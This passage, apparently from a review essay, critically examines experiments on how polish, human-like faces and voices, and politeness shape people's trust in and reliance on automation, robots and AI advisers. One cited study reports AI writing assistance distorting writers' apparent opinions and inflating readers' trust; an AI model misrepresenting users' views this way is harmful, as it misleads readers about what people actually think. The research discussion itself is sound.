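Weinstock and colleagues took this one exception as a hint that looks affect trust and satisfaction less in automation than on shopping apps and websites, and called for more research. This is plausible, because a navigation system's mistakes give drivers evidence that a visitor to a website seldom gets. But similar falls in trust don't settle the question, because people could still have trusted the attractive display slightly more at each level of accuracy.

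Barthou, Kemeny and colleagues (2010) found something similar in an earlier experiment, *Driver Trust and Reliance on a Navigation System*. They tested two navigation systems on 14 people in a driving simulator, and both systems made the same errors at the same points. One showed a realistic picture of the next junction with a red arrow on it, and the other showed the arrow on a grey background with lines for the roads. In some sessions the systems contradicted the road signs or directed the driver into a one-way street.

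Drivers said they trusted the realistic system more. Trust in both systems fell by similar amounts after the errors. But when a system contradicted the road signs, drivers were no more likely to follow the realistic one. Differences between drivers were much larger than any difference between displays. One group followed the wrong directions 70% of the time, and the other did so 14% of the time.

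Trust ratings changed, but the experiment detected no change in reliance. With 14 drivers, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drivers in the more reliant group faced the one-way street with the realistic display six times and drove into it five times, but six cases are too few to support a conclusion. The difference in trust also can't be attributed to looks alone, because the realistic picture contained more information about the junction. Barthou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether drivers responded to its appearance or to the extra detail.

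### The car with the broken radio buttons

*In UX We Trust* (Frison and colleagues, 2019; UX means user experience) varied looks, ease of use and reliability in a single experiment. In a driving simulator, 48 students aged 19 to 26 supervised a partly automated car that steered and controlled its own speed. The car drove at 120 km/h on a motorway and came up behind 12 slower vehicles. For one group it detected all 12 and slowed down by itself, while for the other it missed 3 and the driver had to brake to avoid a crash.

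Each student took four five-minute trips, each with a different infotainment screen on a tablet beside the wheel. The screens controlled the phone, music and air conditioning and had nothing to do with the driving. Each screen was a different combination of attractive or ugly and easy to use or faulty. On the faulty screens, a button needed two to eight presses to work. During the trips, students followed spoken instructions such as "call John", and after each trip they rated their trust and distrust on seven-point scales.

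| What differed | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Car detected all vehicles / missed 3 of 12 | 3.91 / 2.55 | 2.34 / 3.56 |
| Screen easy to use / faulty | 3.40 / 3.06 | 2.80 / 3.10 |
| Screen attractive / ugly | no significant difference | 2.81 / 3.09 |

The car's driving affected trust most, with a difference of 1.36 points between the two groups. The faulty screen lowered trust by 0.34 points, a quarter as much, which is a large effect for a screen that controls the radio. Frison and colleagues report no interaction for trust, so a working screen seems to have raised trust in the unreliable car about as much as in the reliable one, although with groups this small the study could have missed a modest interaction. The friendly face in the previous section's example follows the same pattern.

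Frison and colleagues conclude from the last row that good looks can reduce distrust but can't increase trust. That conclusion may be too strong. The trust and distrust scores come from the same questionnaire and were strongly negatively correlated. A difference can be significant on one scale but not the other even if looks affect both to a similar degree.

A halo is easier to see in the ratings of the car's practical qualities. These averaged 4.05 with the attractive screen and 3.54 with the ugly one, a gap nearly as wide as the one between working and faulty buttons (4.10 and 3.49). One student in the unreliable group said they trusted the car with the easy, attractive screen most because it had performed best on that trip, though it had performed equally well on all of them. Hoff and Bashir's model would predict that remark. But trust was also closely correlated with feeling secure (r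 = .75) and, negatively, with unpleasant emotions (r = −.79), as the affective route would predict. Students gave all these ratings after the same trip, so the ratings can't show which came first.

### Did the drivers behave differently?

The braking data are ambiguous. In the reliable group, the median driver never braked with either screen. In the unreliable group, drivers with the easy, attractive screen pressed the brake a median of 7 times, compared with 5 for those with the faulty, attractive one. But their presses were shorter, at a median of 1.99 compared with 2.65 (presumably seconds). How hard they pressed did not differ.

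Frison and colleagues interpret the longer presses as a sign that people drove more carefully when the interface was poor. But drivers also braked less often with the poor interface, which suggests the opposite. Multiplying the median number of presses by their median length gives a crude estimate of total braking time, which was nearly the same for both screens, at about 14 seconds with the good one and 13 with the faulty one. The car missed only three vehicles, so drivers who braked seven times don't look complacent either. The difference in number is also less certain statistically than the difference in length. Frison and colleagues set a significance threshold of .008 to allow for multiple tests, which the overall difference in length passes (p = .004) and the difference in number does not (p = .012).

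Drivers' reaction times when the car failed to detect a vehicle would have been more informative than the published measures, which cover only how often, how long and how hard they braked. Even reaction times would need careful interpretation, because a driver who has to press a button eight times to make a call is looking at the tablet instead of the road. Several students said they trusted the car less because the faulty screen distracted them from supervising it, which is a reasonable concern.

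### Was it a halo?

Frison and colleagues repeatedly told students to rate the car as a single system. A car whose buttons fail is a worse system than one whose buttons work, so students who gave it a lower rating may only have been following instructions. The experimenters would have had to ask about the driving separately to find out whether the screen changed students' opinions of it. The interviews suggest that it did for some students, but the trust scores can't confirm this.

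The experiment also made the screen hard to use by having its buttons fail unpredictably, whereas screens are normally hard to use because the menus are confusing or the text is too small. The faulty screen was therefore an unreliable component of the car. The result shows that failures in one part of a machine reduce trust in the whole, but it does not show whether a confusing but dependable menu would do the same. The unresponsive buttons in the cash machine experiment raise a similar problem.

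The comparison of looks is cleaner, because the ugly screens worked as well as the attractive ones. But the contrast was fairly mild. In a pretest with possibly as few as five raters per design, the "ugly" screen scored slightly above neutral for attractiveness. An uglier screen might have had a larger effect.

The experimenters told the students that they would try four different types of automated car. A student who believed that each screen came from a different car, perhaps with a different design team, may not have been wrong to treat the quality of the screen as a clue to the quality of the rest. One student who experienced the missed vehicles said that a working infotainment system left them free to concentrate on other things, "because I know this works".

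### When polish is evidence

Whether it makes sense to infer competence from polish depends on how often the two go together. Suppose that half of all decision aids are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, and that 70% of the good ones have a polished interface but only 40% of the poor ones do. Of every 200 aids, 70 good ones and 40 poor ones are polished, so a polished aid has a 64% chance of being good, up from 50% before the user sees the interface. Users would therefore be right to trust polished aids somewhat more.

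A polished interface stops being a useful sign of competence once anyone can produce one easily. If good and poor aids are equally common, and 95% of the good ones and 90% of the poor ones look polished, a polished aid has a 51% chance of being good, barely better than the 50% chance for any aid. Users may still trust polished aids out of a habit formed when polish was a better guide to quality.

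How much appearance should matter also depends on the user's other evidence. Using the original figures, suppose that someone has watched an aid give 12 right answers in a row. The chance that it is a good aid is now 99.6% if its interface is polished and 98.5% if it is plain, so the interface should barely matter. But if the aid got 9 of the 12 right, a score typical of neither good nor bad aids, the chances are 51% and 23%. Appearance can therefore influence even a perfectly rational user whose experience with an aid is mixed, which makes it harder to call every effect of appearance on experienced users a bias.

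The same design choice can improve both how an interface looks and how well it works. *Aesthetics and usability of in-vehicle navigation displays* compared electronic maps that differed in detail, abstraction and colour. Maps with minimal detail produced the best performance and received the highest evaluations. Removing clutter made the maps more pleasing and easier to read, so a driver could have used appearance to choose the more usable map.

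People's judgements of a website's usability after a 50-millisecond glance are very stable, with a correlation of .92 between repeated ratings, but they are less dependable as a guide to what the site is like to use. *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* concludes that what people expect from a first look is a poor measure of what they find in use. If a glance can't reliably reveal how easy a website is to use, it seems unlikely to reveal how accurate a diagnostic aid is, since accuracy is even harder to judge from appearance.

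People also don't seem to discount looks when they suspect a chart is meant to persuade. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) collected ratings of charts and their presumed makers. Viewers rated more attractive charts as more trustworthy, and beauty alone accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. The link was stronger when viewers thought the maker wanted to persuade than when they thought the maker wanted to inform. A cautious viewer would rely less on looks when the maker wants to persuade, since such a maker has more reason to make the chart attractive. These are correlations between ratings, however, and people who already trust a chart may find it prettier.

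Even when an interface's polish is a valid sign of competence, it can at best help users tell more reliable aids from less reliable ones. Within a single aid, relying on polish produces only an acceptance shift, meaning that users accept more or less of the aid's advice whether or not it is correct.

### Polish in AI tools

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an AI assistant to test part of the supposed chain from interface to trust. They randomly assigned 270 Reddit users in the US to see an assistant that displayed one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Displaying three functions made people think the assistant could do more things, but had no reliable effect on the other five outcomes.

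People who thought the assistant could do more also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent also rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. A survey alone would have suggested that a richer display makes an assistant seem more intelligent, which then leads people to trust it. But random assignment showed that changing the display affected only how much people thought the assistant could do. This is a reason for caution about the many studies of looks and trust that rely on correlations, although a list of functions isn't the same as visual beauty.

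Asking people directly what makes them trust a tool has similar limits. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), 165 people imagined they were about to have hip surgery and rated how much parts of a medical AI system's screen added to their trust. Showing the answer as text scored highest, at 4.42. The picture of a hospital in the background scored 4.01, slightly more than the use of the hospital's own brochures as the source of information (3.89), even though the source, unlike the picture, affects whether an answer is right. But nobody saw a version without the picture, so the ratings reflect only what people believed had influenced their trust.

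With chatbots and writing tools, much of the polish is in the text itself. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average than unassisted ones. The advantage was larger when the AI had made the text a less faithful guide to its writer, at 2.49 pence with a lot of distortion and 0.58 pence with little. This isn't a test of polish alone, because the readers were deciding whether to trust a person and the AI had changed the writers' apparent opinions as well as their prose.

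*Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that readers considered scientific texts more credible after the texts had passed through a series of AI systems. Trust ratings rose for both hedged and assertive originals, from 3.56 to 4.30 for one and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the other. The effect on what readers said they would do was less consistent. Similarly, the navigation drivers trusted the realistic display more but followed it no more often.

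An AI tool can also make users' own opinions sound more polished. *Diptych* (2026) describes a tool that helps music producers compare their track with a reference recording. After using it, they wrote longer and more technical judgements, mentioning compression, stereo width and tempo in beats per minute where they had earlier given a plain impression. Expert support for the judgements did not increase correspondingly.

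## Human-like faces, voices and bodies

A face or voice could affect trust by making the system itself seem like a person, whereas a well-made screen may do so by suggesting a competent maker. Anthropomorphic design means giving a system human-like looks, a human-like voice, a name or human-like behaviour. It ranges from a photograph beside a line of text to a life-sized robot that gestures as it talks. Researchers disagree about whether such features increase trust, and about why they would.

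### Do people treat computers as people?

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people apply social rules to computers, a theory known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) recounts that people in the early experiments were polite to computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were using a machine.

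Nass and Byron Reeves explained this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain developed fast, automatic responses to social cues and has had no time to develop separate ones for machines. If they are right, experience with computers should not weaken the effect.

According to the rival account, which comes from research on automation, people judge machines more strictly than they judge other people. They expect a machine to be nearly perfect, and they take an error as a sign of a fault that will recur. They forgive the same error more easily in a person, because it may have been only a lapse.

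According to CASA, a human-like face adds another social cue and should strengthen a response that people already have. If the rival account is right, the face should lead people to judge the system by the gentler standard they use for each other, so most of the face's effect should appear after the system has made mistakes.

One of the best-known CASA experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does, and the students behaved as if this applied to computers. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, though each group had only about ten people.

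Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original scripts, and both groups averaged 5.7. A sample of that size could miss an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. The original effect was more than one and a half standard deviations, so the replication is strong evidence against an effect near that size, at least for these participants and this kind of computer.

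Heyselaar suggests that the effect depends on novelty, since few people in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that behaved socially. This is consistent with a chatbot study she cites, in which people who talked to the same chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable and believable each time. But the replication tested only one old technology, so it can't show that novelty is the reason. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite on both.

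The replication is also narrower than its title suggests because, like the original, it deliberately avoided faces, voices and names, and the computer never called itself "I". It therefore tested whether people behave socially towards a computer without these cues, and it measured politeness, not trust. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did, but this is still an expectation rather than a finding.

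Recent evidence also counts against the stricter-standard account. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated advisers based on large language models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human ones. In another, people rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. If they held machines to a stricter standard, they should have quickly stopped following its advice. Perhaps people apply that standard only to machines they expect to be exact, such as calculators and alarms.

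### The doctor and the gears

The diabetes study by Pak and colleagues, which used a smiling doctor and gears, is a simple test of a human-like picture. The doctor was a photograph that did not move or speak. The participants were 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 older adults aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic. Some in each age group answered the questions without the app. After each question, participants learned whether their answer was correct.

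Participants could agree with the app, disagree and pick another answer, or first "peek" at the alternatives, which lost them 30 seconds. The experimenters scored dependence on the app as 4 for agreeing at once, 3 for agreeing after a peek, 2 for disagreeing after a peek and 1 for disagreeing at once.

| | Younger, no app | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, no app | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
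|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49% | 62% | 65% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| Seconds per question | 40.5 | 42.9 | 26.8 | 89.2 | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | – | 4.46 | 5.40 | – | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence (1 to 4) | – | 2.98 | 3.29 | – | 3.09 | 3.34 |

The version with the doctor raised younger adults' trust by almost a full point, to roughly the level at which older adults trusted both versions. Both age groups also depended on it more, but the small differences in accuracy between the doctor and gears versions were not significant.

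The results on speed are less clear. Pak and colleagues write in their discussion that people of both ages answered faster with the doctor than with the gears, but the difference was not significant in their own test, which combined the age groups. Older adults' speed barely differed between the two images. Younger adults were 16 seconds faster with the doctor, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that this gap is too large to be chance (t is about 3.3). But this is weak evidence, because the comparison was chosen after looking at the numbers.

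The dependence score doesn't show whether the doctor helped people use the app well, because excellent and poor judgement can produce the same score. Someone who agreed at once with all 20 right suggestions and rejected all 10 wrong ones would score 3.0, almost exactly what the gears groups scored, yet those groups got little more than 60% of the questions right. Accuracy is more informative, and no group did better than the 67% a participant would have got by agreeing with the app every time. The pattern looks like an acceptance shift, but Pak and colleagues do not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so nobody can calculate d' from the paper.

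Human-likeness may also not have been what mattered, because the photograph showed a smiling medical professional. Pictures of a stethoscope or a smiling gardener could have helped separate the effect of apparent expertise from that of a human face. The doctor was a woman in her mid-twenties, and Pak and colleagues suggest that older adults may have responded differently because they felt less affinity with someone so much younger. They mention earlier work in which people preferred computer voices with a personality like their own.

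### Loss of trust after errors

If people forgive humans more than machines, a human-like adviser should keep their trust longer once it starts to fail. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice from an agent in the form of a computer, an avatar (an on-screen character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

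Trust in the more human-like agents fell less as the advice got worse, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The difference was larger when participants were more uncertain. That makes sense, because people who can't easily check an answer have to rely mostly on their impression of the adviser. When the agents also behaved in human-like ways to repair trust after errors, the differences between them largely disappeared.

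de Visser and colleagues use these results to reconcile the two accounts. In their view people respond to machines and to humans differently, and how human a machine seems determines which of the two responses it gets.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a later experiment, found little evidence that trust in a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer resisted decline as their recommendations became less reliable. The 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, heard a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. As reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to 0%, trust fell in somewhat different ways for the four agents.

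This test differed from the original in some respects. Every participant worked with all four agents and may have noticed that they were all getting worse together. If the 96 words were divided evenly, each agent gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability, so 67.5% and 50% reliability differed by only about one error. The final drop to 0% may also have been too large for any face to reduce its effect on trust. Still, the effect disappeared when the task changed to vocabulary learning, so it isn't a dependable basis for design.

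Even if trust resilience is real, it isn't obviously a good thing. Suppose people who get 60% of questions right on their own have been following an aid that was always right, and its accuracy then drops to 50%. Those who keep following it score 50%, while those who abandon it score 60%. In the next round, those still following it will get every question wrong if it fails completely and every question right if it recovers fully, while those who abandoned it will still score 60%.

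Resilience therefore helps when failures are temporary and the user would otherwise give up for good. But in the experiments by de Visser and colleagues, the advice only got worse. Unless participants had started with too little trust, the agents that kept their trust longest became the most overtrusted. Users can't tell from an agent's face whether a failure is temporary.

Human-like behaviour after an error may matter more than looks. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two construction-like tasks. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. Trust then partly recovered, by 44% in a delivery task and 38% in an information task. Most of the recovery was in people's views of how the robot communicated, with less in their views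 of its competence. These figures compare people before and after the apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without it.

### A car with a name and a house with four voices

In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) criticised earlier work, including the diabetes study, for changing a system's appearance without checking whether people then credited it with human qualities. They argued that people trust a machine more when it seems to have a mind, because a mind suggests that it can do its job well. This fits Hoff and Bashir's model, in which design affects trust through perceived performance.

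Waytz and colleagues had participants in a driving simulator drive a normal car, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or a self-driving car that also had a name and a voice. Those with the named, speaking car reported trusting it more. When the researchers staged an accident, these participants also stayed calmer, as measured by heart rate, and blamed the car less. The heart rate result is useful because people can't adjust their heart rate to please an experimenter as easily as they can adjust their answers to a questionnaire.

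Whether these effects are desirable depends on the car. Blaming the car less is appropriate if it could not have prevented the accident, but dangerous if it could have, and a driver who stays calm may be slow to take over. If the voice tells drivers what the car is doing, some of the extra trust may come from that information rather than from how human the voice sounds.

Different voices can also lead users to see a system as separate parts. A modern car or home has several automated functions, and one may fail while the rest work well. Ideally the user would lose trust only in the faulty one, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Studies of aircraft gauges and drones have often found that a faulty component lowers trust in reliable ones. In one experiment, giving the drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes didn't prevent this, perhaps because people still saw them all as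 drones.

In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) tried giving each component of an automated system its own voice and name. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it was 60% reliable in the living room and still perfect in the other rooms. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

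| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the living room fell by similar amounts in both groups. Trust in the other rooms stayed about the same with four voices. With one voice it rose by 19 points, so the failure did affect trust in the other rooms, but in the opposite direction from what earlier studies would suggest.

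Lopez and colleagues prefer the four voices because students who heard them based their trust in each room only on that room. But these students gave the reliable rooms a trust score of 42 out of 100, which is low for automation that had never made a mistake. Students who heard one voice ended up closer to the truth, and they separated good rooms from bad ones by 44 points, compared with 18 for those who heard four. In Lee and See's terms, four voices gave better specificity, while one voice gave better calibration and resolution. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge the calibration reading, but point out that the reliable rooms had not changed, so a change in trust in them must have come from the living room. Both points seem right. Students may have seen how good the other rooms were by contrast with the failing one.

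The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Across both groups, use fell for the living room and rose for the other rooms. On average, use in the other rooms rose from about 34% of trials to 51% with one voice and stayed at about 35% with four, but this difference between the groups was not significant. As with the navigation displays in the previous section, the design changed ratings but didn't detectably change behaviour. The experiment also had no version without human voices, so it doesn't test whether a system should have characters at all.

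### The average effect and its limits

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 78 studies in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*. Across all outcomes combined, human-like design had a medium positive effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation. But they found no consistent gain in task performance or in how safe people felt, and the effects varied widely with the setting where people met the robot.

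An earlier meta-analysis of on-screen characters, which Pak and colleagues describe, found smaller effects. Across 25 studies, adding a face correlated .16 with people's opinions of an interface (roughly 0.3 standard deviations) and .09 with their performance. The comparison is loose because the two meta-analyses covered different outcomes. The difference might also mean that a robot's body affects people in a way that a face on a screen can't.

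Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, directly tested the effect of a physical body. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants briefly saw a series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A human-like robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot was either a life-sized machine in the room or a projection of similar height.

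The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they still reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference to how often they reversed their answers. Participants did notice the robot's body, since they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent and more alive.

A second experiment paired each of 423 online participants with one of three robots. The first looked and gestured like a human and talked about the participant's choices. The second said the same things but looked like a machine with a camera. The third looked like the second but showed its verdicts in a text box. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of cases, respectively. Conversation therefore seems to have added three or four percentage points, and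 a human shape nothing more. The advice was random, so the extra reversals could not reflect better judgement. They reflected a small increase in an already large willingness to accept worthless advice from any of the robots.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, which probably helps explain why they deferred so much. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that a human shape may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in a task of remembering images.

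### Experiments with AI advisers and chatbots

The largest recent experiment found that people can see a system as more human without trusting it more. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and more than a fifth how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul, although such things are prominent in academic questionnaires.

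The researchers then built those cues into a chatbot and tested it on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied the speed of its replies, expressed empathy and asked follow-up questions. The least human-like one had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they talked mostly about everyday matters such as food.

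People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives, and the two versions received practically the same amount. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than the average effect across outcomes in the robot meta-analysis.

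Hoff and Bashir's model predicts this result. The design didn't change what people thought of the chatbot's abilities, so it didn't change their trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. But a game about entrusting points measures whether people expect fair treatment more than whether they expect correct answers, and a chat about food gives people little reason to worry about errors, so the result might not carry over to medical advice.

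Within individual countries, the human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one version of it lowered trust in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these comparisons exploratory. They estimated the effects of three designs on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone.

*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 536 people in China watched an AI presenter talk about sleep and health. Every version had the same core content and was labelled as AI-generated. A more realistic presenter with more gestures and a more personal style gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, but had no significant direct effect on their trust in the information. The analysis did find an indirect link,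 in which a stronger sense of company went with higher ratings of the presenter's credibility, which in turn went with more trust. However, participants gave all three ratings at the same time, so people who trusted the information may simply have rated the presenter and the sense of company more highly too.

Adding human-like features, such as a name and a cartoon face, doesn't always make automation seem human to users. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found that simple cues neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it.

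Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured reliance instead of trust ratings. Each participant predicted either people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants answered, saw advice from three AI systems that were each right exactly 70% of the time, and then answered again. One group saw plain advisers. Another saw advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, which a separate check confirmed seemed more human.

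The human-like advisers made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance in any of the tasks. In the income task, when the plain advisers disagreed with them, people switched to the right answer in 65% of the cases where they had been wrong, and abandoned the right answer in 62% of the cases where they had been right. With the human-like advisers, the figures were 64% and 57%. People were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad with either kind of adviser.

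Each group had only about 30 people per task, too few to detect a modest effect. The experimenters also recruited the groups with human-like advisers later, instead of assigning everyone at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some opinions did change. In the dating task, people found the human-like advisers more useful (4.19 compared with 3.30). In the income task, people who saw faces were more likely to say they had trusted their own prediction. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people see a plain AI as an authority on numbers, and that a human face weakens this impression. If so, human-like design could sometimes reduce deference to a machine.

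People may also be influenced by an adviser they dislike. In two experiments in the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot, that contained false details. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two, which tends to make people uneasy. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the false details misled participants, even when the experimenters drew participants' attention to their trust in the robot.

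## Politeness, warmth and confident wording

A system can be polite or rude even without a face or voice. It can interrupt, blame the user for a mistake, open with a compliment or state a guess as a fact. Hoff and Bashir call this communication style. A compliment, like a picture of a doctor, doesn't help users tell which answers are right, but it could make them accept more or less of the system's advice, or change how carefully they read it.

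Christopher Miller, who designs systems that work alongside people, began writing about the manners of machines in 2000 because he thought many "intelligent" interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do and carrying on after it had stopped being useful. Helicopter pilots also found early versions of one of his own projects, an assistant called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, far too eager to help.

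Miller argues that people learn how others should behave and then expect the same of any complex, partly autonomous machine, much as the CASA theory holds. He explains politeness through the idea of face, a person's wish for others to treat their aims as important. Demands and corrections threaten face, and polite wording softens the threat. Automation etiquette also includes when a system speaks and how long it waits.

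Miller's team changed the helicopter assistant so that it could join the crew's discussions, state its intentions and take instructions. Pilots accepted it more readily, and performance seems to have improved. But stating its intentions also gave the crew information, so politeness may explain only part of the improvement.

### An aid that interrupts

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on automation etiquette. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated aircraft engine with an automated aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. At each level of reliability, the aid's etiquette was either good or bad. Bad etiquette meant interrupting participants repeatedly and being impatient with them.

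People diagnosed faults less efficiently with the reliable aid when it had bad manners, and more efficiently with the unreliable aid when it had good manners. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, a master's thesis at Clemson University, points out that people performed nearly as well with the polite, 60% reliable aid as with the rude, 80% reliable one. According to Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, the two aids also earned comparable trust, and Parasuraman and Miller did not explain why.

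The study is too small to establish that good etiquette can make up for 20 percentage points of reliability. It had only 16 participants, a mix of pilots and non-pilots, so "nearly as well" could hide a sizeable difference. The polite aid was also still wrong 40% of the time, and its politeness at best helped people to cope with those errors.

The result for trust is less reassuring than the result for performance. If people trusted a 60% reliable aid about as much as an 80% reliable one, they seem to have trusted the less reliable aid too much or the more reliable one too little. One defence of their judgement is that Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a system will help a person reach a goal, and an aid that interrupts at the wrong moment is less helpful, however accurate its advice.

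That defence also suggests a simpler explanation of the experiment's results. Someone reading an engine gauge when a message appears may lose their place, whether or not they find it rude. Interruptions would then make diagnosis worse even for a person with no social expectations of machines. The same difficulty arises with a screen so clumsy that users misread it.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by adding interruptions with no social meaning, such as a beep at the same moments, to see whether they do as much damage. Another way is to keep the timing the same and change only the tone or the words. Later experiments that did this got quite different results.

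### Rude words without interruptions

In *Could you be a little nicer?*, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues, including Parasuraman (2009), had 14 people send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation. An automated assistant recommended a choice for each request in a friendly or rude tone of voice, and it was right either 80% or 60% of the time. People were more accurate with the rude voice. They were least aware of what was going on when the assistant was friendly and unreliable, which is when they most needed to pay attention. These results were preliminary and came from a very small group.

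Guyton, Pak and Rovira (2024) ran a larger experiment at Clemson with the same two levels of reliability and an aid without human features. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance* reports that bad etiquette could increase users' reliance on the aid, which improved performance when they used its most capable version. Bad etiquette also raised workload and lowered users' self-confidence.

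According to Guyton's thesis, the experiment's analysis covered 204 students, who had ten seconds at a time to find the closest pair of symbols on a map. Half played a taxi dispatcher matching taxis with customers, and the other half played a battlefield commander matching friendly units with enemy ones. For half of the trials, the aid listed possible pairs with their distances in no particular order, and for the other half it sorted the list with the best pair at the top.

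The aid was polite or rude only in the feedback it gave after each answer. The polite version praised right answers ("great job") and apologised when the student got one wrong. The rude version just confirmed right answers and responded to mistakes with messages like "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

| | Good etiquette | Bad etiquette |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
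| Correct matches, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct matches with the sorted list | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Reported reliance on the sorted list (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in working without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

Total trust hardly differed between groups, ranging from 222 to 225 out of 400. But the total is an odd measure of trust, because one of the four questions it adds up was about how confident students were that they could manage without the aid. The polite group scored higher on that question, and the rude group scored higher on reliance, at least with the sorted list. These differences push the total in opposite directions.

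People tend to use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a system can increase reliance by lowering users' self-confidence, even if their trust in the system doesn't increase. For example, a student who keeps reading "you are wrong" has a reason to pick the top item on the system's list next time.

This looks like an acceptance shift, which would help only if the aid is good enough, although Guyton gives no separate figures for right and wrong advice that would confirm it. Guyton suggests that neutral or slightly rude systems might help train overconfident beginners, but acknowledges that they increase workload.

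There are other reasons for caution. The rude version showed its messages about mistakes in red with exclamation marks, while the polite version used no colour for them, so students may have noticed their errors more and learned more from them. Guyton also suggests that blunt feedback kept students alert, made the task seem more important or gave them an opponent to beat. The differences are small, and the statistical tests seem to treat each student's four blocks of trials as coming from four different students, which would make a chance difference between groups look more like a real one.

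### Why the experiments disagree

The Clemson aid never interrupted anyone. It was rude after the student had answered, too late to disturb that decision, whereas the engine aid was rude while people were trying to think. This difference is more important than the Clemson aid's lack of human features, which doesn't explain the disagreement because Parasuraman and Miller also describe their systems as "largely unpersonified machines".

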